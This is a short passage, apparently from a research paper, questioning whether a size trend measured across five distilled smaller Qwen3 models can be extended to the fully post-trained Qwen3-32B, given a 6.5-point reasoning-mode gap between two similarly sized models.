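Students made by the same recipe can show how a behavior changes with size within that group, and the five smaller Qwen3 models are a reasonable series for this. Extending their trend to Qwen3-32B requires assuming that four stages of post-training have the same effect as learning from a model that went through them. There is reason to doubt that, because Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B are almost the same size but score 6.5 points apart in reasoning mode.
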